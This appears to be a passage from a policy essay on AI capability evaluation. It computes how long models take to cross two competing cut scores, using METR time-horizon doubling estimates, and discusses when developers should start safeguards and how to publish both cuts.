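A candidate who scores between two cuts may never improve. The leading AI models probably will, so a disagreement between methods becomes a disagreement about when to act. If the measure of ability doubles every D months, and two methods put the cut at C₁ and C₂, models cross the higher cut later by about

D × log₂(C₂ / C₁) months.

For example, suppose one method sets the cut at tasks that take a person 8 hours and another sets it at 16 hours. The higher cut is one doubling above the lower, so if the length of tasks models can complete doubles every four months, models reach the higher cut about four months later.

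Estimates of the doubling time for METR's 50% time horizon are close to this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for METR's original chart. In January, METR (2026) estimated 131 days, or about 4.3 months, for the period since 2023. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives 3.6 months for the chart that METR updated in November, crediting The Information. The table also includes a hypothetical slower doubling time of 12 months.

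| Higher cut divided by lower cut | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.2 months | 1.4 months | 3.9 months |
| 1.5 | 2.1 months | 2.5 months | 7.0 months |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 4.3 months | 12 months |
| 4 | 7.2 months | 8.6 months | 24 months |

The slower rate may be more realistic for some work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart badly overstates how long a task AI can handle in real research. He says OpenAI's own measure of that length, at an 80% success rate, grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on the chart implied. If a capability threshold concerns this kind of messy work, the gap between two cuts could last much longer than four months.

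The doubling time also depends on the test. METR's estimate fell from 165 days to 131 when METR changed its tasks and the software that runs them. The change lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. A panel that had set a cut in hours on the old tasks would have had to set it again on the new ones.

Errors that multiply every time horizon by the same amount affect the calculation less. If measuring people differently doubled all the horizons, models would cross both cuts about four months earlier, but the interval between the crossings would stay the same. *WeirdML Time Horizons* suggests that differences in the human baseline affect the horizons more than the doubling time. The calculation therefore predicts how long the gap will last better than when it will start.

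Real models also improve in jumps. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, twice its estimate for the previous leader, which was two months older. That model would have crossed cuts of 7 and 11 hours on the same day. METR's best estimate placed it above a cut of 8 hours but below one of 16. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the model could have been below both cuts or above both.

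### Using two cuts

A developer with only one cut score could commission a second exercise that uses a different method and judges who work independently of the first panel. For the hacking threshold, the trial on the replica network is the natural choice, because it uses observations of real systems instead of guesses about an imaginary one.

The developer could then publish both cuts and the evidence that would help readers choose between them. McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to predict how models will perform in the near future and to say how much time they allowed for interpreting results before release. With these predictions and both cuts, a reader could estimate when a model would enter the disputed range and whether the developer would be ready. If some details might help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues want the developer to show them to an independent body, which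 confirms in the published report that it has seen them.

Acting at the lower cut makes sense when a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm. Suppose needless safeguards cost c for each month they are in force, and each month of unprotected danger costs d. If q is the chance that the danger begins at the lower cut and not the higher one, the developer should act at the lower cut when

q > c / (c + d).

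If a month of unprotected danger is nine times as bad as a month of needless safeguards, a 10% chance of danger is enough to justify the safeguards. If it is even worse than that, the developer might have to act below both cut scores, because a third method might have given a lower one.

Safeguards also take time to build. If they take six months and the horizon doubles every four, a developer that wants them ready at a cut of 8 hours must start when models reach

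8 × 2^(−6/4) ≈ 2.8 hours.

A developer that waited until models reached 8 hours before starting would finish after they had passed 16 hours. Gekker and colleagues recommend testing at levels somewhat below the threshold as well as at it, which would show the developer when to start.

Before either exercise begins, the developer should decide how it will combine the results. One possible rule is to use the lower cut unless the exercise behind it included fewer systems than an agreed minimum, such as 20. At the same time, the developer should fix the cost ratio, which moved one cut by ten tasks in the invented example, and decide how evaluators will score cheating. Gekker and colleagues argue that disputes about a threshold do much less harm at the design stage than after the results are in.

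### Objections

Outside checks can be slow. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR's investigation at Anthropic took four researchers 11 weeks. On a scale that doubles every four months, models improve by about 55% in 11 weeks. But METR was measuring progress, which an evaluator has to do again as models change. A panel takes a day or two to set a cut score, and a developer can use the same score for several models as long as the test and the threat stay the same. The trial with real users is the expensive part, so a developer might run it only for thresholds where a mistake would be catastrophic, much as Shepard reserved her composite approach for certification.

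Few people who understand virology or hacking also understand what AI systems can do, and a second panel needs more of them. But a developer that can find only 16 could still split them into two panels of eight, one for each method. AI judges may not be a good substitute. They nearly matched teachers when setting a pass mark for medical students, but the tasks given to models in METR's November update depended more on judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations the models designed useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

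**False alarms.** One participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* warned that a red line set too early could hold back useful work, though he said one set too late would be useless. Gekker and colleagues also worry that people will stop trusting an evaluation that is too strict, and may then ignore it when a real danger appears. To reduce both problems, a developer might monitor use more closely and start work on stronger security at the lower cut, and restrict access at the higher one. This works only if the early measures are enough for the danger that might already exist between the cuts.

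A company with two cut scores can choose to publicise the result from the more lenient one. Making a rule in advance for combining the cuts gives some protection, but outsiders need to know that the company followed it. Mother Jones notes that outside evaluators currently have only as much access as company policies allow. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up their work. Cut scores are much less likely to contain such secrets. A company could give both cuts and its rule for combining them to an outside body before it tests a model, and that body could publish them with the results.
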